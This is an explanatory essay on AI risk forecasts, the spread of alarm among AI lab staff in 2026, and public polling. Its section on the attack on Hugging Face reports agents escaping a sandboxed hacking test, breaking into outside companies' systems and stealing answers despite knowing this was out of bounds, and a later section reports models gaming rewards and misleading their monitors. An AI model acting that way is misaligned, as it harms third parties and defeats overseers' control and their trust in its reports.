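The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), fixed some of the tournament's problems. It was smaller, dealt only with AI and included video calls. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants who worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism or by staff of Coefficient Giving, which funded the study.

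At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.10 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 percent. Many participants whose estimates changed did not attribute the change to the discussion. Kestin and Soares found that a single talk at Harvard shifted newcomers' views more than this, but the people in the institute's study already knew the subject or had spent weeks reading about it.

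The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for the result. The two sides also largely agreed that very capable AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 percent.

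They disagreed more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics thought that AI systems were less likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction, that killing every human would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the median probabilities were much closer, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. Many skeptics found even their own low estimates worrying.

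These disagreements rested on different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and inferred that a more intelligent newcomer is dangerous to everyone else. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

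Commenters on the study drew opposite lessons from that last difference. One pointed out that people who predict something unprecedented have to argue in steps because they cannot point to past cases. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their good judgment strongly suggests that it is weak. The second point has some merit, but the same kind of people gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold at the Olympiad by the date it did. Their caution about complicated arguments may serve them well in general but lead them astray when a technology is improving unusually fast.

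The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics unmoved by theory said a real demonstration would affect them, and concerned participants said they would worry less if none appeared. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap. If each answer closed 5 percent of the remaining gap, halving it would take about 13 answers.

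### Forecasts in 2026

In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's announcement came ten months later. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that across 68 of the panel's forecasts, experts expected much faster progress than the public did.

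The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. The median superforecaster thought AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public.

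When the survey opened, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success took a skilled person about 1.5 hours. Experts expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panelists still expected artificial general intelligence to be decades away. The institute defined it as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Headlines about "AGI by 2050" leave out that condition. The typical expert gave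 roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, which is half of the 80 percent.

The question's wording adds some uncertainty, because most experts might not agree that AGI exists until well after it does. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised an earlier report because of a similar confusion between forecasting an event and forecasting what the panel would say about it.

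The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress and has shortened its timelines three times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in August. Even then, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

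On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They calculated that, if the estimate is right, the speedup is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. But the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to three times the earlier rate of progress.

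Other insiders responded differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi was surprised mainly that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, since the labs had been describing one for months. Yet in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam's objection to benchmarks applies here too, since OpenAI's figures for real work grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* would imply.

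The gap in timelines has not closed, even though almost everyone has moved in the same direction. The panel and the AI Futures Project were predicting different milestones, and the panel answered before METR's report, but these differences cannot account for most of the 20-year gap. It will be clear quite soon if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, or if the Anthropic staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 are right.

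### From abilities to catastrophe

Insiders have earned more trust on how quickly AI will improve than the public or the superforecasters of 2022. Someone who has relied on the panel's medians has reason to move their own dates earlier, perhaps by years. The record does not justify adopting the most extreme dates, since progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted.

Faster timelines alone would not have produced agreement about extinction. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent. The experts in the same survey raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, so the superforecasters' new estimate was still only half of the experts' original one.

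The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to show whose forecasts were better, because both sides thought one was very unlikely this early. Suppose a concerned forecaster in May 2023 gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and spread the risk evenly over the years. That forecaster would have put the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 at about 1 percent, and a skeptic would have put it near zero.

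Forecasters' accuracy about AI scores on mathematics tests is less relevant to catastrophe than their accuracy would be on questions such as whether AI systems resist shutdown when nobody has told them to, and whether their developers notice. Many of the questions from both studies will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts in the tournament gave that a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent.

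The forecasting record is already relevant to how soon the danger might come, however. The invented bus dispatcher in Ohio gave a 15 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 and thought it was a problem for her grandchildren's time. She can't tell from these studies whether 15 percent is too high or too low. But if very capable AI arrives decades earlier than she assumed, much of whatever danger there is could fall within her own working life.

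## How alarm spreads inside the industry

Weeks of argument changed few minds in the forecasting studies, but during 2026 lab staff became far more willing to say in public that AI frightened them. More than 1,100 of them signed an open letter in July. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, and within a week Anthropic's chief executive said he mostly agreed with Coxon. The best-documented cases suggest that many insiders were already worried and became more open about it, rather than catching the alarm from one another or reacting separately to the same events.

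### When copying is sensible

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of the information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. They do this because copying gives them the best chance of being right, not because they are foolish or timid.

Suppose researchers take turns saying whether a new AI system is dangerous or safe, and they start out thinking the two equally likely. Each has run one private test, which gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. The first researcher bases her verdict on her own test. If the second researcher's test agrees with her verdict, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin.

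When the first two verdicts match, the third researcher should repeat them even if her own test disagrees. Her result would cancel out the first verdict, but the second would still slightly favor the same conclusion. The fourth researcher is in the same position, because he knows the third would have repeated the verdict whatever her test found. Everyone after him also repeats it, regardless of their own tests.

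Suppose the system is safe. The first two researchers will both say "dangerous" if both tests are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or if the first test is wrong, the second is right and the coin lands the wrong way (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105). A wrong cascade starts with probability 0.195. The same reasoning gives 0.595 for a correct one, so the pair starts a cascade of either kind with probability 0.79. Otherwise, their verdicts differ and cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. About 25 percent of cascades (0.195 ÷ 0.79) settle on the wrong answer.

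If 100 researchers end up agreeing in this way, they are correct about 75 percent of the time, hardly more often than a single test. If all 100 had reported their own results instead, the majority would almost never be wrong. A cascade is fragile because it rests on the evidence of about two people. One contrary public test result would make some researchers trust their own tests again.

The model fits a lab only loosely. Researchers there can explain why they are worried and show each other their results, which makes a wrong cascade less likely. Copying can also spread calm, if each person sees that nobody else seems concerned. Lichtenberg (2026) says in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that cascades of belief can amplify true warnings as readily as false ones, though in the model above correct cascades are three times as common as wrong ones.

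### When people wait for others to speak

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a different process in 1978. The people in his model already know what they want to do, but most hold back until enough others have acted. The number each person waits for is their threshold.

Suppose 100 employees of a lab are all afraid of what it is building. Each will speak out once a certain number of colleagues have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each number. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the employee with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first speaker, and 99 people would stay silent. Although the two workforces have the same opinions and nearly the same willingness to speak, a journalist would describe the first as in revolt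 and the second as having one eccentric employee.

A small piece of bad news can have an equally large effect. If news at the second company lowers everyone's threshold by one, the two people who were waiting for two colleagues now need only one, and all 100 speak out. Neither the news nor the influence of colleagues would have been enough alone.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for saying in public something other than what one believes in private. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who brought it about. When most people hide their views, each of them underestimates how many others agree. If the staff of an AI lab are frightened but say nothing, the lab looks much the same, even to them, as one where nobody is frightened.

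Open letters and resignations can both show people in the industry what their colleagues think. The organizers of a letter can publish hundreds of names together, so that nobody has to go first. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes a letter about military AI, which said that government pressure on the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A resignation reveals only one person's view, but that person gives up a job, so colleagues have more reason to believe it. Resigning can also free someone to talk, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks.

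### Warnings from 2023 to early 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. In May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run those labs, all signed it. The sentence committed them to nothing, which is probably partly why they could agree on it. Their signatures may also have made it easier for their staff to mention extinction at work.

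Criticizing one's own employer remained harder. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for managing the risks of powerful AI, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports that their departures spurred other former employees to speak out.

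In June 2024, a group of current and former lab employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which lists dangers from deeper inequality to human extinction. They wanted more openness from the companies and better protection for whistleblowers. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers. The group also accused OpenAI of asking departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it. Such agreements raise people's threshold for speaking out, so the silence of most OpenAI staff in 2024 is poor evidence that they were calm.

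Another wave of alarm came in February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma left the Anthropic team that builds safeguards against misuse, warning that "the world is in peril". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that he left partly to write poetry, and that an OpenAI researcher quit the same week over ethical concerns. Neither departure drew the kind of response that Coxon's did seven months later.

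### The attack on Hugging Face

By the summer, insiders had a company's disclosures to react to as well as one another's warnings. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was also the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

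On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, in a sealed environment. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face's live systems and took the test answers. Hugging Face noticed and contained the breach days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own work. Axios adds that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

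Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic also disclosed escapes by its own models, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts the two announcements about a week apart.

The incident was much closer than a laboratory demonstration to what people who feared a loss of control had predicted. Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company, and the sealed environment had failed to contain them. Still, they were pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them, a high score on a hacking test, and a company with no special access to the agents stopped them.

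### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff of rival labs published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the research down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

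This caution helped attract signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi praises the word "pacing" and the decision not to spell out the worst dangers, because these choices let people with different views of the risk sign. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was 2 to 20 percent or 90 percent.

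On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list, which had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By September there were more than 1,300. At least five-sixths of the signatures therefore dated from the first day or earlier, which makes it unlikely that many people signed because they had read the published list. But someone had to collect the names before publication, and people may well have copied colleagues while the letter was circulating privately.

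The letter also roughly indicates how many staff were willing to sign a mild statement. Zvi reproduces figures from the evening it was published, which give the signatures as a share of the employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

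Most employees didn't sign, but some may never have seen the letter, and the employee totals include recruiters and salespeople. Anthropic's higher share of signers may reflect who chooses to work there as much as anything staff learned after they arrived. Leike, for example, had moved to Anthropic and signed as one of its employees.

The circumstances were also nearly the reverse of those in 2024. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said his company had helped shape the wording. A junior researcher at Anthropic therefore risked little by signing and may have felt some pressure to. People can falsify their preferences by exaggerating a fear as well as by hiding one, and readers can't tell from a list of names whether the signatories did either.

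Some signers' comments sound less like company policy. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, "and right now I kind of wish it was harder".

### September 2026

The September alarm began at OpenAI, two days before Coxon resigned. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the same day that it had built an "automated research intern". On Tuesday, OpenAI announced its proof of a Millennium Prize problem. Coxon posted that evening, when staff at every lab had just seen striking evidence of progress.

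Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He said executives and senior researchers chose sensible phrases for the press, but he heard them "express fear privately". He also said in the thread, most of which NDTV reprints, that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt locked in a race. He urged other researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions". In Granovetter's terms, he was asking people with higher thresholds to follow him.

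Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in it would have become his. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticized just as publicly. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would make companies do so later. His account is therefore better evidence of what his colleagues said in private than of any particular failure at Anthropic.

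Some of those colleagues confirmed his account the same night. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He said he considered the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", according to a copy of his thread kept by The Code. Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

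These replies set the episode apart from earlier resignations, which the labs had met with silence, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The post adopts Zvi's term for the episode, a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had been hiding because others have done so. The term fairly describes how quickly the replies came, but it exaggerates how well the views had been hidden, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed the July letter. They became blunter in September, since the July letter mentions losing control of AI but not extinction.

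On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the companies to improve AI more slowly. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed mainly about the danger. Coxon had written that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities, while Amodei insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

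Chief executives may have endorsed caution without believing in it, because a company that refuses to do so after its rivals have can look reckless. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The September statements are therefore better evidence of what Hubinger and Marks believe, since they said more than their employer needed them to, than of what the chief executives believe.

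### Axios's November report

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models were safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes the two technical problems behind this view. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models were finding ways to earn rewards while bypassing their restrictions. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but the most advanced internal systems were hiding their reasoning or writing misleading explanations for their human monitors.

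One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Employees disagreed about whether to stop training new models and whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Several worried that executives would put profit before safety. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that they thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

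Axios spoke to more than two dozen people for the report, fewer than one in 500 of the roughly 16,000 employees the two companies had on LinkedIn in July. People who talk to reporters are also unlikely to be typical. But the complaint about executives is informative because making it would not please an employer. In July and September, staff and management had expressed the same worry in public, so an employee could have joined in to please the company. By November, some employees were anonymously accusing the same executives of not worrying enough.

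### Contagion, shared evidence or candor

Three processes could have produced this sequence. Insiders might have changed their minds because they saw the same evidence, or because their colleagues seemed worried. Or their views might have stayed much the same while they became more willing to state them. Researchers could distinguish these processes if they could track private worry separately from public statements.

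| Process | Private worry | Public warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Rises soon after new incidents or test results, at every lab | Rise at about the same time |
| Information cascade | Rises after colleagues speak, without new evidence | Rise as more people are persuaded |
| End of preference falsification | Is already high and changes little | Rise suddenly once a few people have spoken |

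The attack on Hugging Face best supports the idea that shared evidence spreads alarm. Everyone in the industry could read OpenAI's disclosure on the same day, regardless of who their friends were, and the letter followed within a week. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of faster AI development, said the breach forced a pause in training. He later said society might need time to adapt to new abilities. Safety researchers had been giving him similar warnings for years, so their influence does not easily explain his change of tone.

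But the attack cannot have started the alarm. Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism in June, and rival companies probably needed more than a week to agree on the wording of a joint letter. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* cites the commentator Andrew Curran, who noticed that people he knew at the labs began to change their attitude in June. He attributed this to how persistent the models had become and to what staff were seeing in internal tests. This is one person's impression, but if he is right, some insiders were responding to evidence that outsiders couldn't see, as the exposure explanation predicts.

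Candor explains more of what happened in September than persuasion does. Coxon offered no new test results. The colleagues who confirmed his account had already signed the July letter, and Amodei had publicly given a p(doom) of 10 to 25 percent before, so none of them needed Coxon to persuade them. The main uncertainty is how many of the thousands of employees who said nothing became more afraid after hearing that the head of alignment science was afraid, since nobody has published a count.

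Seeing that others were worried sometimes made people more hopeful, the opposite of what we would expect if fear simply passed from one insider to the next. Zvi wrote that the July letter "noticeably increases my hope" of survival, partly because he had not known such a statement could attract so much support. Kokotajlo also became more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Both men already thought the danger was severe, so they mainly took their colleagues' alarm as a sign that somebody might act.

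Monthly anonymous surveys of lab staff since the spring would have distinguished the three processes fairly well. Some of the evidence may still exist in dated internal messages, which a company could use to check whether employees who spoke up in September had told colleagues of the same fear in March. A company could also compare teams. Shared evidence would be the better explanation if worry rose equally among people who worked closely with safety researchers and people who rarely met them, whereas contagion would be the better explanation if worry spread from team to team through friendships, with a delay.

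Researchers could also run an experiment by giving the full record of the Hugging Face attack to AI researchers at the frontier labs and to equally qualified researchers elsewhere, and asking both groups what it implied about the risk of catastrophe. Similar answers would suggest that the evidence itself was alarming. If the same documents alarmed the lab staff much more, something about the people who join the labs, or about working there, must be affecting how they interpret the evidence.

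Shared evidence would not make the insiders' opinions independent, since a thousand people who read about one attack have learned of one attack.

### Insiders who are not persuaded

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works at neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, read the same evidence differently. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he describes Coxon as sincere and says a substantial group of lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, have similar views. But he thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, while disasters such as AI attacks on critical infrastructure deserve serious debate. He reports that his friends outside the two companies commonly say people inside them work with "a religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress.

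His remarks about lab culture are impressions, but he also has a technical argument. He expects "lossy self-improvement", his term for a process in which AI helps greatly with mathematics and programming, but human bottlenecks and the models' weak intuition and creativity keep research from accelerating out of control. He concedes that the people he disagrees with have repeatedly forecast AI's abilities better than he could have, but he doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next.

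Lambert is somewhat encouraged that AI agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do the task they had been given. A reader commented on the essay that this was little comfort, since any widely used system will sometimes receive faulty or malicious instructions. The reader also quoted a finding by METR and Redwood Research that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but that this rarely limited what they did. Lambert and the reader accept the same facts, so more publicity for the incident would not settle their disagreement.

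People could also sign the July letter without sharing Coxon's fears. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed it while opposing any attempt to stop AI development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. In September, Ball warned that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible" if people did not act.

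Lambert fears that the episode has left little room for people who take AI's risks seriously but don't expect extinction. They may now be the ones under pressure to keep quiet. An Anthropic engineer who said the chance of extinction was negligible would be contradicting both the chief executive and the head of alignment science. If an engineer who believed this kept quiet, the silence would be as easy to misread as that of frightened OpenAI staff in 2024.

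## How warnings reach the public and what they change

Jacob Coxon's colleagues could judge his warning against what they saw at work. Most of the public heard it second-hand, through news stories, politicians and shared posts. Polls over the following weeks found widespread fear that AI could threaten humanity, but showing that the warning caused this fear is much harder. Liberals were far more concerned about extinction than in 2023, but conservatives were not, and Americans' views of how AI would affect their daily lives barely changed between March and September 2026.

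### How a warning grows or fades

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues published a framework called the social amplification of risk to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm, while some serious ones cause very little. They compared news of a hazard to a radio signal that passes through "stations" such as scientists, reporters, officials, campaign groups and friends. Each station picks out part of the message, interprets it and passes it on, and can strengthen or weaken it.

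How strongly people react to an event depends partly on how much they hear about it, how far experts disagree, how dramatic the story is and what it symbolizes. It also depends on what the event seems to reveal about the future. The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, but many Americans took it as a sign that nobody fully controlled nuclear reactors. Such reactions have further effects, such as new laws and distrust of companies that had nothing to do with the event, which Kasperson and colleagues likened to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. Few people think about some serious hazards. A common example is radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer.

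The framework is better at describing events than predicting them, because a researcher can always look back and find stations that strengthened the signal if people became alarmed, or weakened it if they didn't. The word "amplification" also implies that somebody can compare the reaction with the true size of the danger. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, so here the word can only mean that a message reached more people or became more alarming as it spread, whether or not the alarm was justified.

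### From a post on X to the Senate

VandeHei and Allen say Coxon's warning on X was viewed 142 million times within about 36 hours. One person can account for several of those views, and many X users live outside the United States. Even so, the post reached far beyond the people who normally read about AI safety.

Dario Amodei and others had been giving Axios warnings like Coxon's for years, and VandeHei and Allen credit tone and timing for the reaction to Coxon's. Timing seems especially important. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, warning of a world in peril, OpenAI's agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. By September, reporters and politicians had a recent incident to connect with Coxon's warning.

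Politicians passed on Coxon's warning within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, renewed his call for a way to shut AI down in an emergency, and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a briefing for senators. Most surprisingly, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and one of the Senate's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, so his alarm is weaker evidence of the post's effect than Cruz's.

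The following Tuesday, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and The Pulse of NH reports that he later met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Republican voters therefore heard conflicting messages from their own side.

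News about public opinion also became more alarming as it traveled. *Politico* published a poll on 16 September in which 17 percent of Americans considered it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. *Politico* summed this up as 63 percent of Americans saying that AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams, a left-wing outlet, quoted that summary but used the word "fear" in its headline, although a person can see a moderate risk without being afraid. The Russian news agency Interfax, in *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, opened by saying that more than half of Americans were sure AI could do it. Both outlets gave accurate figures further down, but a reader who saw only the top of either story would have thought Americans were more frightened than the poll supports.

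### Polls after 8 September

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the *Politico* poll, which the London firm Public First conducted online. YouGov ran a poll for CBS News later the same week. Quinnipiac University published its own on 30 September, and Ipsos followed in October with the poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | US adults | Result |
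|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| YouGov for CBS | 16 to 18 September | 2,051 | Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people |
| Quinnipiac | 24 to 27 September | 1,202 | 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| Ipsos | 9 to 13 October | 2,545 | 33% saw a high risk of human extinction |

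The Public First poll helps explain why the other results differ so much. Another 15 percent of its respondents said the risk was very small, 7 percent saw none and 15 percent could not say. A journalist could therefore truthfully report that 17, 37, 63 or 78 percent of Americans thought AI might destroy humanity, depending on what level of risk they counted. The 37 percent who saw at least a significant risk are close to the 33 percent who told Ipsos a month later that the risk was high. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" included much smaller risks, and 35 of its 73 percentage points came from people who were only somewhat concerned.

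Even after weeks of news about rogue machines, Americans in three of the polls worried more about other dangers than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS respondents also worried more about human misuse than about models acting by themselves. In the Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Extinction ranked last among the risks.

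The polls agree more closely on what people wanted done. Eighty-six percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Given four options on the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, mainly because most thought the United States had to compete with China and many hoped for medical discoveries. When Public First offered only a pause, because AI was already "good enough", or continued development, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. So the share who favor stopping depends heavily on whether slowing down is an option.

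### What had changed

High numbers in September are evidence of an effect only if the numbers were lower before, and few of the questions were asked earlier with the same wording.

| Question | Earlier reading | After 8 September | Same wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% | Yes |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% | Yes |
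| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% | Yes |
| AI as a threat to humanity (Quinnipiac) | 54% (May 2023) | 73% | No |
| AI destroying humanity (YouGov for Yahoo, then Public First) | 53% (October 2025) | 63% | No |

Quinnipiac's question about daily life has the closest baseline, and the two-point fall since March could be chance. Most of the movement came earlier, and the public was already souring on AI well before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a rise from 44 to 55 percent in the share expecting more harm than good in the year to March 2026. The share with no opinion fell by seven points over that year and the share expecting more good than harm fell by four, so more of the change came from undecided people than from people who had been optimistic. Gallup's polling with Bentley University shows a similar shift. Semafor's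 *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults surveyed in May thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent the year before.

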